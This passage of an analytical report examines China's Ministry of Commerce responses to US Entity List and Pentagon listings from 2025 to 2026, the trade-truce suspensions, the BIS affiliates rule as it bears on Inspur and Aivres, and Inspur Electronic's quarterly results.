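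On 14 May, in answers translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), the ministry said it was carrying out the Geneva agreement by suspending its measures against all 28 entities on the export control list and all 17 on the Unreliable Entity List. The suspension was for 90 days, except for the six companies added to the Unreliable Entity List on 9 April, for which the ministry gave no end date.

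China accepted the word "countermeasures" and so acknowledged that these listings were a response to the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons it had given in April. If a drone maker threatened China's security by working with Taiwan, a tariff agreement would not have reduced that threat.

The 2 April date in the agreement does not establish what provoked China's countermeasures, because a response to the March listings could also have come after that date. The US commitments in the Geneva statement are stronger evidence, because they consist entirely of tariff reductions. If China had blacklisted American companies partly because of the listing of Inspur and other Chinese entities, it gave up that pressure without any published concession on the Entity List.

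The suspension replaced the ban with a licence requirement, so Chinese exporters still had to apply to the ministry before sending dual-use items to the American companies. In August, China promised to maintain these steps, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

### The November deal, and what the United States kept

The next agreement, which Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea, also covered earlier measures. China would suspend or remove all its retaliatory non-tariff measures since 4 March 2025, including its listings of American companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). On 5 November the ministry ended its measures against the companies it had listed on 4 March but only suspended those against the companies it had listed on 4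 April, according to Akin's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025).

China also suspended the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and the stricter checks on graphite. It suspended only the second clause of the December notice, so the ban on exports to the US military stayed in place. For rare earths, the White House said China would issue general licences for American users and their suppliers.

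These suspensions are still temporary. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a two-month extension from 10 November 2026, and the ministry granted the same extension for the 11 companies on the Unreliable Entity List. The suspension of the mineral ban now runs until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

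The United States did not agree to remove any of the March 2025 names in return. The White House's list of American actions includes a cut of 10 percentage points in the fentanyl tariffs, longer tariff exclusions and a pause in measures against Chinese shipping. The only item connected with the Entity List is a one-year suspension of the affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties. Washington extended that suspension in November 2026, as Ma reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). The suspension may have helped some unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, but not the six Inspur companies, because BIS had listed them by name.

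## How the ministry answered later US listings, and where Inspur stands

In September and October 2025 the ministry protested each new US listing in much the same terms as in March, and again promised "necessary measures". In June 2026 it openly retaliated, but over a Pentagon list of companies rather than the Entity List.

### September and October 2025

On 12 September 2025 the US Commerce Department added Chinese entities in semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace, trade and logistics to the Entity List. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "unilateralist and bullying practices". It had made the same charge when BIS listed Inspur Group in 2023, but not in March 2025. The ministry also said that the United States was placing its own interests above "the development rights of other countries". This wording is the ministry's own English, and it supports Xinhua's version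 of the March statement, which referred to the right of countries, rather than companies, to develop.

The ministry also objected to the timing, asking what the United States intended by listing Chinese companies just before trade talks were due to begin in Spain on 14 September. In March it had said only that the listings were bad for the atmosphere.

On 13 September, the ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips and a separate one into whether US chip policy discriminated against Chinese companies. It may have timed the announcement to answer the US listings of the day before, but it can hardly have prepared the anti-dumping case overnight, because such cases normally start with an application from domestic producers that officials must examine. The White House later listed an end to China's investigations of American chip companies among China's commitments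 in the November 2025 deal, so the investigations at least became something China could bargain with.

On 25 September the ministry put three US entities on its export control list. MOFCOM (2025) said the entities endangered China's national security and interests. It did not mention any US listing, so the ministry did not present the move as retaliation for one.

The ministry protested against the affiliates rule on 29 September, the day BIS announced it. It said the rule would seriously disrupt "the international economic and trade order", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025). The same day, it protested against Japan for adding Chinese companies to its own export control list. But it welcomed Japan's removal of two others and offered to work with Tokyo on further removals, an offer absent from its reported remarks about the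 United States.

After another round of Entity List additions on 8 October, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying a country's laws to conduct outside its borders. This is more precise than an accusation of bullying, and US export rules do apply to conduct abroad. The footnote 4 designation on the Inspur entries is one example, although it covers only goods made with US technology.

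One day later, on 9 October, China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths. Again, a package of that size must have taken longer than a day to prepare. On 16 October, the ministry's spokesperson He Yongqian came closer to linking the two disputes. According to Porylo's *U.S. Has Damaged Atmosphere For Dialogue*, she told reporters that the United States had issued 20 measures against China in just over 20 days since the talks in Spain, "seriously damaging the atmosphere for dialogue". Her examples were port fees on Chinese ships and the expansion of the Entity List to "thousands" of Chinese companies, presumably including the affiliates.

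In March and April, the ministry's spokespeople did not raise the Entity List at their press conferences. By October it was one of the ministry's main public complaints, although He Yongqian did not say in the reported remarks that the rare earth controls were a response to it. The affiliates rule was also a much larger provocation than the addition of a batch of new names.

### How the affiliates rule applies to Inspur

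The affiliates rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. It would not have closed the gap that Inspur Electronic benefited from between 2023 and 2025. At the end of 2025 Inspur Group held 32.12 percent of Inspur Electronic, and a wholly owned subsidiary of the group held another 0.39 percent, according to 浪潮信息's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), the server maker's annual report. The group was by far the largest shareholder, since no other held more than 2.4 percent, but its stake was below the 50 percent threshold. The rule therefore would not have covered Inspur Electronic if BIS had listed only the parent.

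Inspur Electronic's own listing therefore matters more under the rule, because it also affects the companies that the server maker owns. In 2025 the company added nine subsidiaries, closed one and sold one. With the rule in force, suppliers would need a licence to sell to any foreign subsidiary at least half owned by Inspur Electronic, whether or not BIS knew the subsidiary existed. Without the rule, a new subsidiary is in roughly the same position as Inspur Electronic before March 2025.

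The rule does not appear to cover Aivres, the California server maker. Asia Times describes the rule as applying to foreign companies, and Aivres is American. Inspur's reported stake of about a third would also be too small. Aivres's current ownership is unclear. Some Chinese commentators have claimed, without citing any official announcement, that it now belongs entirely to China Greatwall Technology Group, which China's central government owns. China Greatwall is not on the Entity List, so the rule would not apply if they are right.

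The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 for a year, as part of the trade deal. A few days before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. BIS gives no reason for the extension in the document, but says it will consider public comments on the rule in future rulemakings, so it has not abandoned the idea.

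In the same week, China extended its suspension of measures against American companies for another two months. The ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed at their eighth round of trade talks, held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Both sets of suspensions now expire at about the same time, which suggests that each government is keeping its blacklist powers ready in case the other uses its own.

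### The retaliation of June 2026

The ministry had no more Entity List additions to answer after October 2025. By 12 November 2026, the United States had gone longer without posting any than at any time in more than a decade, according to *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026). The administration had held off adding more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The pause coincides with the trade truce, which probably explains some of it.

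The next confrontation came on 8 June 2026, when the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, added several companies to its list of alleged "Chinese military companies". This list restricts the Pentagon's own dealings with the companies on it.

The ministry responded on 13 June, first with familiar complaints about national security, supply chains and companies' rights. It then told the United States to revoke the measures and treat Chinese companies fairly, or China would "take resolute and effective countermeasures". In March 2025 it had made only a vague promise of "necessary measures".

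The ministry carried out the threat nine days later, on 22 June, when it put ten US entities, including the company Aveox, on its export control list. It cited national security and non-proliferation, as it had in April 2025, but this time it added that the decision was "in response to the U.S. government's egregious act" of enlarging the US list.

On the same day, China's Ministry of Finance told government buyers not to purchase products made by 46 US companies. Like the American measure, this concerned government purchasing. The Commerce Ministry explained the two steps together at a press conference on 25 June. It said that the US list had seriously harmed Chinese companies and that China "has no choice but to take countermeasures" (MOFCOM, 2026). It described all the American companies as military-related.

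The ministry may have responded more firmly partly because the two countries now had an agreement to defend. President Trump had visited Beijing in May, and in its 13 June statement the ministry accused the United States of disregarding what the two leaders had agreed there. In March 2025 there was no such agreement, and Beijing was still trying to start talks.

The retaliation also carried fairly little risk, because Chinese government offices probably bought little from American military suppliers and the ministry did not restrict a mineral or threaten a large consumer company. When a reporter asked on 25 June whether the US list would affect the results of the Beijing summit, the ministry did not answer directly. It called for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the September trade talks went ahead.

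In the June episode, the ministry used its announcement to tell Washington what it was retaliating for. That makes the absence of any link to Inspur in April 2025 more significant. The ministry's practice could have changed in the fourteen months between, but if it meant the April blacklistings as an answer to the March additions, it could easily have said so.

### Are the six Inspur companies still listed?

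The six entries are very probably still in force. The trade deals did not include their removal, and Asia Times' timeline of Inspur's dealings with BIS, published in September 2026, does not list a removal.

BIS sometimes lifts restrictions. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that one Chinese entity had come off the list around the time of the November 2025 deal. It also reported that Arrow Electronics, a distributor, won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action. Inspur would find it harder to get such relief, because its parent is also listed and the accusations against both are military.

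### New US action on Aivres's trade

Since the listing, American attention has shifted to Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China. In October 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Cotton (2025) cited a press report that the chips had passed through an unnamed Inspur subsidiary on their way to a Malaysian data centre.

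A month later the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced at the time, from Aivres to Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a company in Jakarta was operating them, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had gained access to them there. Lawyers said this was legal. Some summaries of the Journal's story say instead that the chips went to China.

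The New York Times investigation of September 2026 found a much larger trade, with servers containing Blackwell chips making up more than $3 billion of the $5.6 billion in technology that Aivres exported to Southeast Asia. IANS reported that the machines went on to China, while Asia Times said that they served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba, which could have used them remotely. Four officials told The New York Times that federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was not clear how far they had got.

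BIS tightened the general rules in May 2026, issuing guidance that chipmakers need a licence to sell advanced computing products to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is based elsewhere. Whether this affects Aivres depends on who owns it and whether BIS would apply export guidance to a sale inside the United States.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 bears more directly on its business. It requires a licence to send advanced computing products to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts products whose final recipient or user has its headquarters in the United States. Because the exemption depends on where the customer is based, being American would not help Aivres if it were selling to an Indonesian company.

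The rule also requires a licence for advanced computing products in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Renting chips in Jakarta to a startup in Shanghai is one such arrangement. Neither measure names Aivres, and it is too early to know how strict BIS will be in granting licences.

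### Inspur Electronic's results since the listing

Inspur Electronic's sales grew 43 percent in 2025, the year of its listing, to 164.8 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion), but net profit rose only 5 percent, to 2.4 billion yuan. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from the annual report, and the 2026 figures are taken or derived from *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%* (文, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper.

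| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| April–June 2025 | 33.3 | 0.34 |
| July–September 2025 | 40.5 | 0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | 44.1 | 0.93 |
| January–March 2026 | 35.5 | 0.61 |
| April–June 2026 | 48.9 | 2.35 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.0 | 0.98 |

Revenue fell by 29 percent in the first full quarter after the listing. The drop is consistent with suppliers having stopped selling to the company, but quarterly revenue also depends on the timing of a few large orders, since a single customer accounted for 39 percent of sales in 2025. Some buyers may also have ordered early to get ahead of new restrictions.

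Inspur's revenue and profit fell year on year in the third quarter of 2025. The brokerage analysts 陈 and 刘 (2025), in *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气*, blamed this mainly on fears of a backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US controls. If they are right, the worst year-on-year result came mainly from doubts about an American chip rather than from the Entity List. Their explanation also implies that Nvidia chips still mattered to Inspur's business months after the listing, although it does not show who was buying them.

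The annual report reveals little about chip supply. Five suppliers provided 74 percent of the company's purchases, and the largest provided a third, but the report identifies them only by number. The risk section mentions trade barriers and a shortage of some key components, which it attributes to demand for AI. It does not mention the Entity List. The company said it still imports some of its materials.

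The signs of a move towards Chinese chips are clearer. In 2025 Inspur Electronic introduced the SD200, a server that links 64 Chinese-made AI chips in one machine, and the HC1000, which connects large numbers of them. A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney argued that Aivres gave Inspur time to make this change by keeping it supplied with Nvidia hardware. That is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the products Inspur is selling.

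Profitability is harder to interpret. The gross margin on Inspur's main business fell by about two percentage points in 2025, to 4.8 percent. The company could have paid more for parts after losing its usual suppliers, but reselling very expensive chips at a small mark-up could also explain the thin margin. Inspur sold only 4 percent more units in 2025 than in 2024, so most of its growth came from higher prices per machine. The margin recovered to 8.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to 中财网's *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026), a digest of company figures and brokers' comments. Brokers attributed part of the exceptional second-quarter profit to the rising value of the company's stockpiled components.

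These figures count against the ministry's prediction of severe harm if it meant that the listed companies' businesses would collapse. Inspur Electronic is larger and more profitable than before its listing. But the figures don't show how much it would have earned otherwise, because demand for AI servers was rising everywhere. A report that Inspur published with IDC forecast that China's AI computing capacity would grow by 43 percent in 2025, the same rate as Inspur's revenue. Capacity and revenue are different measures, but the match suggests that the company roughly kept pace with its market. With unrestricted access to American chips, it might have grown faster than the market.

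The ministry also spoke of harm to "legitimate rights". Sales figures cannot show whether that harm occurred, because a company can lose the ability to buy what it wants and still make money with what it can get. Inspur Electronic was also only one of 80 listed parties, and it had a large home market and a surge in orders to fill. A small quantum company that needs one particular American instrument could have suffered far more.
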